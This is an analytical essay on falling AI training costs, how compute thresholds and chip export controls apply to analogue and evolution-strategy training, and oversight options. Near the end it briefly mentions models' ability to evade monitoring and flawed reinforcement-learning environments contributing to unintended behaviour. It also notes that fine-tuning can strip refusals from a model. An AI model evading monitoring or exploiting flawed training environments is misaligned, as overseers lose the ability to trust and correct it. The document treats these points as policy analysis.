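The smallest GPT-2 has become a standard benchmark for cheap training. The table gives the cost of training a model of that size, calculated at $1.50 per GPU hour, except in the first row, which gives the price Karpathy reported. The speedrun entries all train to the same loss.

| Date | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Karpathy's llm.c | 8 A100s | 90 minutes | $20 |
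| 2024, speedrun starting point | 8 H100s | 45 minutes | $9.00 |
| January 2025 | 8 H100s | 3 minutes | $0.60 |
| Autumn 2025 | 8 H100s | 2 minutes 20 seconds | $0.47 |
| June 2026 | 8 H100s | 77 seconds | $0.26 |

These prices exclude setting up the machines, preparing the data and failed attempts, and a model trained for this little money is very weak. At the same rate, the larger nanochat run would cost about $37. $1,000 would buy 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is enough to train a model with 3 billion parameters by the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter.

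If an alternative to backpropagation needs 100 times as much computation, the 26-cent run would cost $26 on the same GPUs. To match backpropagation's cost, the alternative would need hardware that is 100 times cheaper per operation.

Some of the speedrun's gains come from optimising the program for the chip. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this kind of optimisation as important for cost but always limited in how much it can help. Better architectures and update rules have no such obvious limit, but *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that not all of them will work at larger scales.

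### Fine-tuning on one GPU

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Panchal and colleagues used in their comparison, removes most of the memory that fine-tuning would otherwise need. With each weight matrix W frozen, the layer computes with

W + BA

where B has as many rows as W but only r columns, and A has r rows and as many columns as W. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with r = 16, the two thin matrices have 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. EGGROLL's random changes have the same shape, but here backpropagation trains the two matrices.

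Quantisation stores the frozen weights in fewer bits. A simple 4-bit scheme gives each group of weights a shared scale and rounds every weight to a whole number of steps between −7 and 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, each step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.23 becomes 2 steps, or 0.2. The frozen weights can be rounded this coarsely because they receive no updates, whereas in ordinary training the rounding would erase the tiny updates. The program keeps A and B, which do receive updates, at higher precision.

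The next table applies the earlier figure of 16 bytes per trained parameter to a model with 7 billion parameters. LoRA adds about 40 million weights to this model with r = 16 on every large matrix.

| Method | Frozen weights (GB) | Trained weights, gradients and running averages (GB) | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 112 | 112 |
| LoRA, 16-bit frozen weights | 14 | 0.6 | 14.6 |
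| LoRA, 4-bit frozen weights | 3.5 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

Activations need additional memory, but the 8-billion-parameter model that Panchal and colleagues fine-tuned this way would still fit on many gaming cards. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) combined LoRA with 4-bit weights to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU.

LoRA also skips the weight gradients of the frozen matrices, which saves 2 of the 6 FLOP per weight per token, though checkpointing adds 2 back. Adapting an 8-billion-parameter model to 10 million tokens then takes about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, which is about 16 minutes on an H100 and costs about 40 cents. Small jobs rarely use a GPU this efficiently, but even at a tenth of the speed the price would be $4.

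In PostTrainBench, a test described in Clark's *ImportAI 449*, AI agents get ten hours on one H100 (about $15 of rental) to improve small open-weight models, which anyone can download. In early 2026 the best agent raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent. The model developers' own fine-tuned versions averaged 51.1 percent, presumably with much more time and computation. About six months earlier the best agent had scored 9.9 percent, so newer agents would probably do better.

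### Conventional training is still improving

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from public research. They combined public model recipes and data sets from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44. Hobbyists benefit too, because everything in the comparison was public.

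Progress at leading developers seems to have sped up in 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the next-token loss of the company's models, before fine-tuning, on unseen text from its codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the newest models are below 0.8. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

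By the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, reducing the loss from 0.85 to 0.694, as happened in one year, would take more than 50 times as much computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year, so more spending alone probably doesn't explain the fall, although the law comes from much smaller models and different text. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work.

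The factor of seven may overstate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, because OpenAI's progress in between came mainly from training after pretraining. Part of the acceleration could be a return to pretraining. OpenAI also switched to a larger token vocabulary with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for it. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later fall look steeper. thezvi also attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but doubts that it is.

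*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a matching curve for Anthropic, which also shows loss falling over time. The curves track pretraining loss, so they don't capture any efficiency gains in reinforcement learning, the stage where, according to Kaplan, models learn to solve science problems and write code.

Anthropic's training computation is more direct evidence. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, which is about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP if each ran at 120 trillion FLOP per second.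 Most of Anthropic's 2026 models thus used at most about four times as much computation as GPT-4, and they are far more capable.

### Training over the internet

People who can't afford a data centre might pool their GPUs, but communication is the main obstacle. At 16 bits each, the gradients of a 72-billion-parameter model fill 144 GB, and sending them over a 100-megabit connection would take more than three hours per training step.

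Decentralised methods let each participant train alone for many steps and then send only the total change in its weights, heavily compressed. A hundredfold compression would cut the three hours to about two minutes. Because strangers take part, someone also has to check that their contributions are useful.

The start-up Prime Intellect avoided much of the communication in training INTELLECT-2 (2025). It used reinforcement learning to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Volunteers' GPUs generated and checked answers, which are small files, while a central group of GPUs updated the weights. INTELLECT-2 was slightly better than QwQ-32B at mathematics and programming, but nearly all of its ability came from QwQ-32B, which was trained centrally.

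Covenant-72B, from early 2026, is stronger evidence because its participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model from random weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Clark reports that there were about 20 participants, each with eight B200s, the Nvidia generation after the H100. Software running on a blockchain scored each participant's weight changes and chose which to include.

| Model | Training | Score on MMLU (%) |
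|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Decentralised, smaller model | 32.7 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Centralised, 2023 | 65.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Decentralised, 2026 | 67.1 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores 25 percent. Covenant-72B slightly beat LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the computation (4.8 × 10^23 FLOP against 8.4 × 10^23), though it also had newer data. Communication over the internet evidently didn't ruin the training. But LLaMA-2 was nearly three years old by then, and a run of 10^26 FLOP is about 200 times as large as Covenant-72B's. Clark contrasts Covenant's roughly 160 chips with the tens to hundreds of thousands that are used to train leading models.

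Each participant had to hold a full copy of the model, which needs 1,152 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter before it processes any text. Eight B200s cost at least $240,000 by the prices in *J · Cost Stack*, so the participants weren't hobbyists with gaming PCs. The whole run would have cost about $400,000 in rented H100 time. Pooling hardware split that cost among about 20 participants without reducing it.

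### Wider access and a higher frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training has two effects. More people can afford to train a model with a given level of ability (the access effect), and everyone can train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect). The developers with the most money can therefore stay ahead and usually reach new capabilities first.

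If training became 1,000 times cheaper, an individual with $1,000 could train a model that would cost $1 million today, which would be better than Covenant-72B, and a lab with $100 million could train one that would cost $100 billion today. The lab would still have 100,000 times as much computation as the individual, and if loss follows a single power law, the ratio between their models' losses wouldn't change.

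This symmetry holds only if the saving works equally well at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes improvements that have little effect or even hurt in small runs but help more as runs grow. In an example with invented numbers, a design that activates only some of its weights for each token saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. An improvement like this makes frontier models more capable but hardly widens access. A lab that keeps its methods secret gets the same advantage over other developers for as long as the secret lasts.

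Some alternatives to backpropagation would have the opposite effect. Direct feedback alignment fell further behind backpropagation as language models grew, and the best entries in the Noise contest need more measurements as layers get wider. If such a method became cheap on special hardware, it might help people train small models without helping a leading lab.

The lab's lead also matters less where a fixed level of ability is enough. A criminal doesn't need the best model if a weaker one can already write software that breaks into most small companies' networks. The lab's better model helps only if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses before criminals exploit them. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect governments to have some time to prepare between a dangerous capability's appearance and its spread, but how much time depends on how fast training gets cheaper.

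### What stays scarce

Even if computation were cheap, developers would still need to get enough chips. In 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in all and needed many of them to serve users. Money alone could not have fixed that shortage quickly. A new kind of analogue chip would also be scarce at first, because someone has to manufacture it in quantity, and a lab that can order a million would probably get them before an individual can order one. A new algorithm for ordinary GPUs would spread much faster.

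The cost breakdown omits data, but in Patel and Han's comparison data contributed over three times as much as model recipes. Public data sets give everyone some of this data. Cheaper computation would also make synthetic data cheaper, but it would not give an individual access to private records or the work of paid experts.

The speedrun gives a rough estimate of what skilled labour costs. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model to estimate the work behind each record. Both approaches gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, most of it spent on ideas that didn't work. At an assumed $150 an hour, that comes to about $2,500. METR considers the figure very uncertain. If it held throughout, the 33-fold speed-up over 82 records would represent nearly $900,000 of labour, for a training run that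 now costs 25 cents.

Skill of this kind isn't confined to the big labs. One contributor, who came up with most of the improvements behind a 20 percent drop in the record, worked outside AI and had been studying language models in the evenings for six months. AI systems may also supply some of this skill. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the March 2026 record, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made it about 1 and 1.5 percent faster. METR (2026) also cites estimates of twofold and fourfold productivity gains for researchers working with AI, though the reports behind both urge caution.

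### Starting from someone else's model

Most people who want a capable model don't need to train one. An open model's weights already reflect the developer's computation, data and failed experiments, and a few dollars of fine-tuning can adapt the model to a new purpose. Even if computing became a thousand times cheaper and training from scratch cost $100,000, it would be a poor choice for anyone who could download a similar model.

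Cheap pretraining would matter most to people who want something no open model offers, such as abilities that only closed models have, or a model trained without refusals or data filtering. Fine-tuning can often remove refusals, because the underlying knowledge is still in the model. Knowledge filtered out before pretraining is harder to restore, since someone has to find the missing data and may need far more training than a small LoRA run provides.

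## How compute thresholds and chip controls apply to these methods

Several AI laws identify the most powerful models by the number of operations used in training. US export rules identify powerful chips by the number of operations they can perform per second. Both measures work well for ordinary digital training but less well for the alternatives. A circuit that settles into its answer doesn't perform a clear sequence of operations, and an evolution strategy can perform thousands of times more operations than backpropagation would need.

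### Why regulators count operations

Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens, but they can't test a model's abilities until it exists. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act include an annex on training compute. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission preferred a single threshold that developers can estimate over a list of tasks or capabilities.

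A model's ability also roughly tracks the compute used to train it, so a model trained with very little compute is probably weak. But this relation changes as methods improve, as Anthropic's 2026 models show.

Large runs also need thousands of advanced chips. Only three companies can make chips with the most advanced processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*, so governments can control supply at a few points.

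### The thresholds

The AI Act uses two compute thresholds. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models with narrow uses, such as transcription or weather forecasting, are exempt. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which brings further duties. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

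Three US states set the line ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

| Law | Applies from | Threshold | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | 10^23 | A wide range of abilities |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | August 2025 | 10^25 | None, but developers can contest the presumption |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue, for the heavier duties |
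| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10^26 | Revenue, for the heavier duties |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027 | 10^26 | "Large" developers only, for the heavier duties |

The RAISE Act text from the New York State Senate counts compute from the first training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar rule in Illinois.

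In California and New York, a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois, which modelled its law on California's, uses the same term. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit.

The revenue test matters if training becomes cheap, because an individual or small company that trained a model above 10^26 operations would avoid the heavier duties, however capable the model was. The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

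Earlier bills set a threshold on the cost of the computation instead. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At the rental price and speed used in the previous section, 10^26 operations now cost about $85 million, so the bill would not cover a model just over the compute threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed a threshold set in operations, although fewer cost enough to exceed one set in dollars.

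Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a few models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. A federal executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute figure.

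### Counting an analogue run

The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which computers typically store as an integer of fixed precision scaled by a power of a fixed base. The state laws also count integer operations, so they clearly cover training such as that of EGGROLL's integer language model. None of these definitions mentions analogue computation, and the rest of this analysis is an inference from their wording, not settled law.

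A 512-row crossbar column does 512 multiplications and adds up the results, but its converter outputs only one number. A strict count might include only that number, while a functional count would include about 1,024 operations. Chip makers use the functional count to calculate the speeds they advertise.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Attention and other work that doesn't involve the weights would add about 10^25 FLOP if it makes up 8 percent of the total, as in the Llama 2 layer that Chen, Stouraiti and Verma modelled. The table counts only operations performed in digital circuits.

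| Where the work takes place | Digital operations | EU line (10^25) | State line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in digital circuits | 1.3 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| Forward and backward passes in crossbars, weight gradients digital | 5 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Weight gradients in crossbars too | 1 × 10^25 | Borderline | Below |

If the analogue hardware worked perfectly, all three runs would produce the same model. The example is far beyond current practice, because nobody has trained more than a small network on real analogue devices.

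Regulators might count compute differently. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview, the Commission's guidelines treat compute as a combined measure of model size and training data. If a regulator applied the usual formula to those two numbers, all three runs would count as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission could also designate the model regardless of its FLOP count.

The state definitions are narrower, because they refer specifically to integer or floating-point operations. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly uses the wider term "computational operations", with integer and floating-point operations as examples, and this term would apply more easily to a crossbar. In New York, a new state office will be able to make rules under the RAISE Act and might be able to clarify the question (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

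Operations are harder still to count in physical systems that settle. In the digital simulation by Kerjan and colleagues, settling took roughly 80 extra FLOP per weight. If a circuit settled by itself, an official could count zero operations per weight, the 6 of an equivalent backpropagation run, or the roughly 86 of a digital simulation. The definitions provide no basis for choosing among these counts.

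Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who distils a model into a smaller one must count the original model's compute towards the smaller model's total. If the same rule applied to distillation onto analogue devices, a device that learned from a large digital model could meet a compute threshold even if its own training involved hardly any countable operations.

### Counting an evolution strategy

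Evolution strategies, by contrast, could push a weak model over a compute threshold. EGGROLL's largest pretraining runs used more than 20,000 times as much computation as backpropagation would. At that ratio, the GPT-2 run on 10 billion tokens described earlier would take about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP and exceed the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. The model would still be very weak, and its developer could argue that it lacks general abilities.

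At the same ratio, a model that takes 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train with backpropagation would take 10^26 FLOP with the evolution strategy, which would reach the state threshold. Renting GPUs for the training would cost about $4,300 with backpropagation and about $85 million with the evolution strategy. Few developers would pay that much for such a model, so this kind of overcounting is mostly a theoretical problem on GPUs. It could become a practical one if new digital hardware made forward passes extremely cheap.

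The formula based on parameters and tokens gives a much lower count because it ignores the size of the population. It counts the evolution strategy's GPT-2 run as 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, the same as with backpropagation. The formula is probably a better guide to what the model can do, since testing thousands of random changes to the weights on the same text doesn't give the model any new text to learn from. But a law that limits operations seems to require counting the operations actually performed. The choice between the two counts hardly matters for single-pass local learning, which needs 4 FLOP per weight instead of 6.

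### How export rules measure a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced chips. The text of the main entry, 3A090, in the Federal Register (2025) uses a measure called total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits in the longer input)

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is based on its theoretical peak speed, added up across all its processing units. If the chip can work at several precisions, the highest result counts. The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that also have a high TPP for their area. A second category covers somewhat less powerful chips. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if it is neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

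Chip controls depend much more on a chip's performance than on its type. CSET's *A Growing Yard* points out that even a central processor would need a licence if it passed the thresholds. The control entry lists in-memory processors among its examples, so computing inside the memory doesn't exempt a chip.

It is less clear how the entry applies to analogue arrays, because it covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units". A chip with none seems to fall outside it. But most of the designs described earlier also contain digital processors, and the formula adds up performance over all processing units, not just the digital ones. A hybrid chip could therefore fall under the entry because of its digital part, and its analogue arrays could count towards its total performance.

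The next table applies the formula to figures given earlier. It assumes that the EN100 works at 8 bits and that each company counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations.

| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter optical processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,050 |
| EnCharge EN100 (target) | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 2,000 | 8 | about 16,000 |
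| Neurophos Tulkas T100 (projected) | 470,000 | 4 | 1,880,000 |

If the rules cover optical arrays, the T100 would be at almost 400 times the main TPP threshold of 4,800. The EN100 is a laptop product below that threshold, so the exemption would probably apply. TPP does not measure whether a chip can train a model, and Neurophos did not design the T100 for training.

Anatrix's AX100 solves equations instead of multiplying and adding, so the TPP formula doesn't fit it. Solving 128 equations digitally takes about 1.4 million operations. If the AX100 did this in 100 nanoseconds, it would match a digital chip that performs 14 trillion operations per second. Even at 32 bits, this would give a TPP of about 450, well below the thresholds.

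Some export lists name unconventional computers directly. Entry 4A004 on the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list covers "neural computers" and "optical computers" and sets no performance threshold. The US list has a matching entry. US regulations define a neural computer partly by its hardware's ability to change the weights of its connections in response to earlier data. That definition could describe a chip that trains its own analogue weights better than TPP describes it, but it is uncertain how officials would apply this older wording to such chips.

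### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, US controls dealt mainly with who received the chips. BIS (2026) guidance from May requires a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also advised that selling computing capacity was not itself subject to the export rules. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

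Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The limit applies to a single data centre or to linked centres that share a workload.

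The rule also covers several less direct arrangements:

- If a data centre starts providing this access after it has received the chips, its operator needs a licence.
- Data centres that already provided the access have 90 days to get a licence.
- Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company.
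- If a data centre won't give enough information about its customers, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt if the supplier reports it. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. It also rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights.

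The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s. At the speed of the nanochat run described earlier, these would take two weeks to match the compute of Covenant-72B, ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP, and almost nine years to reach 10^26. The limit is therefore low for training a leading model today. But it only restricts hardware, so a company could do more within it by training more efficiently.

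The same limit is much tighter for an evolution strategy. At EGGROLL's ratio of 20,000, ten months of training on 750 H100s could achieve only as much as backpropagation does with 5 × 10^20 FLOP. For analogue hardware, the result again depends on whether the arrays count toward the limit. If they do, seven T100s would exceed it.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to issue all of it, since BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access and Congress has not passed that bill. The rule is interim, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

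### Chips from older production lines

Analogue chips depend less than digital ones on the smallest transistors. The 28-nanometre array in the earlier comparison was made with a process several generations behind the leading edge. Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC* reports that the three companies, the largest makers of older-generation chips, are spending billions to add capacity at 22 nanometres and above. SMIC is China's leading chip manufacturer, and GlobalFoundries has become one of the largest makers of optical chips on silicon.

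Several US rules use 16/14 nanometres as a threshold. Controls on chip-making equipment refer to "advanced-node" production, which for logic chips means this process generation or newer, or a three-dimensional transistor design. A chip factory that exports an advanced logic chip must also presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise in one of a few approved ways. The November rule narrows these options for designers linked to certain countries. Neither provision covers conventional 28-nanometre chips. The performance-per-area measure counts only the area of dies with three-dimensional transistors, so it gives no usable figure for a chip made entirely with older, flat transistors.

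The total processing performance (TPP) test doesn't depend on the production process, so a 28-nanometre chip with a TPP above 4,800 would still need a licence for export to China if it met the rest of the definition. But an export licence requirement doesn't stop a company in China from designing a chip and having it made there. Equipment controls make this harder, and they concentrate on advanced production. If older production lines could make chips that trained capable models cheaply, those controls would have much less effect on AI, and governments would have to watch many more factories.

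No such chip exists yet, and older production lines might not be able to make one. TetraMem plans to use a 12-nanometre process for its MLX300, which is on the advanced side of the cutoff. Storing a trillion weights would take about 15,600 of these chips. The digital circuits around the analogue arrays, which can use much of a chip's energy, would still benefit from the newest processes.

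## Options for oversight if capable models become cheap to train

Compute thresholds and chip controls work best when only a few organisations can afford to train a capable model. Clark points out in *Import AI 409* that much of AI policy relies on this. He was writing about groups that pool their GPUs over the internet, but a much cheaper training method would be a bigger change. A regulator that can inspect ten large companies can't inspect ten thousand small ones, most of them unknown to it.

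### How far behind would small developers be?

If small developers could match only last year's models, governments would have time to prepare, because large labs would already have tested similar models and officials would know roughly what to expect. Governments would not have this warning if a small developer could match the best models straight away.

The length of the delay depends on how fast training gets cheaper. Suppose a model costs $85 million to train, and a small company can spend $85,000. The company has to wait until training is 1,000 times cheaper, which takes

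years = log(1,000) / log(yearly improvement)

Patel and Han's 44-fold improvement over six years is a factor of about 1.9 a year, which gives a wait of 11 years. The wait would be about 6 years with a threefold improvement every year, and 3 years with a tenfold one. These figures are for training from scratch. Anyone who can download or distil a similar model waits much less.

Well-funded developers can follow the leading ones without waiting for training to become cheaper. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models are consistently months behind American ones on general benchmarks. Qian also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Cheaper training would add more followers, each of which could make a slowdown harder to justify.

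To match the frontier, a small developer would need a method that the leading labs don't have, or one that gains little from their extra computation. Otherwise the labs would adopt it too and stay ahead.

### The argument from the brain

The human brain is the main reason to think such a method might exist. In *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 post, Steven Byrnes defends an old scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that soon far exceeds human abilities. Byrnes considers the cortex a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful algorithm has yet to be discovered, and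 guesses that about one gaming GPU would be enough to train it from scratch.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* makes the weaker claim that the brain's computation is a good upper bound on what human-level AI would need. One rough estimate of that computation over a human lifetime is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than Covenant-72B used and about 1/300 of the threshold in the state laws. At the rental price and speed used earlier, it would cost about $255,000.

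*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that brains are already close to the limits of efficient hardware, which leaves little room for an AI to improve itself explosively. A reader of *contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* objects that the same reasoning would seem to rule out humans pulling so far ahead of chimpanzees. The efficiency argument also concerns how far a machine could exceed the brain, so it doesn't show that matching the brain must be expensive.

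A better objection is that the brain is evidence of what is possible but not of how to do it. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for over a century and still don't know its learning algorithm. In machine learning, several designs now perform about as well as the transformer but not much better, which suggests that most progress comes from scale and data. The brain-inspired methods covered earlier, such as Forward-Forward and predictive coding, have so far been either less accurate or much slower than backpropagation. The second case is therefore possible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Governments still have a reason to plan for it, because most of the options below would fail if it happened.

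### Duties triggered by what a model can do

A capability trigger applies duties to a model once tests show that it can do something dangerous, even if it was cheap to train. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how developers use such triggers in their own safety frameworks. The developer names a capability in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. One kind of test gives novices a simulated version of the task, some with the model and some without, and compares their success rates.

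Amodei wants a similar rule in law. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he favours a ban on training and deploying models above a certain capability level without matching safeguards, rather than a limit on computation. The level regulators choose would determine whether the ban covers start-ups and developers of open models.

Good tests are expensive, and they don't get cheaper when training does. If 10 percent of novices succeed at a task without the model and 20 percent succeed with it, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. At an assumed $200 per person for a day, testing all 400 people would cost $80,000. That is about 0.1 percent of the cost of an $85 million training run, but it would nearly double the cost of an $85,000 one. Small developers would probably need a public body to run the tests for them.

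The tests themselves also have weaknesses. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned that capability evaluations were not on track for the role that policymakers expect them to play. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, partly because models become too capable for existing benchmarks. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier, because about 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors. A threshold based on such a test would soon stop distinguishing between models.

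A regulator can't test a model it doesn't know about. A developer who trains in secret, or who doesn't want to know the test result, would escape a capability trigger as easily as a compute threshold.

### Limits based on prediction loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November 2026 to measure models by perplexity, which reflects how well they predict text. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on his proposal eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, set by perplexity together with other tests. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improve, but would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each one. They want the condition for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor what the models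 do.

A loss limit has a large advantage over a compute threshold if training gets cheaper. A better algorithm reduces the computation needed to reach a given loss, but the finished model still has that loss, so the saving doesn't exempt it from the limit. For this reason, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, quoted by thezvi, thinks perplexity is a much better basis than computation. Measuring perplexity is also cheap, since running a trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of test text takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or $17 of GPU time.

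Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the data and uses loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind this objection, using scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

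| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. In Kaplan's words, loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Laws that count computation can have a related weakness. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that they mostly assume larger pretraining runs lead to better models, just as developers were turning to methods that let a model reason for longer when someone uses it.

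In 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also objects that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to worsen the measured loss without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

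Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add measures of the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the numbers. This is a sensible improvement for a handful of companies, but there could never be enough auditors for thousands.

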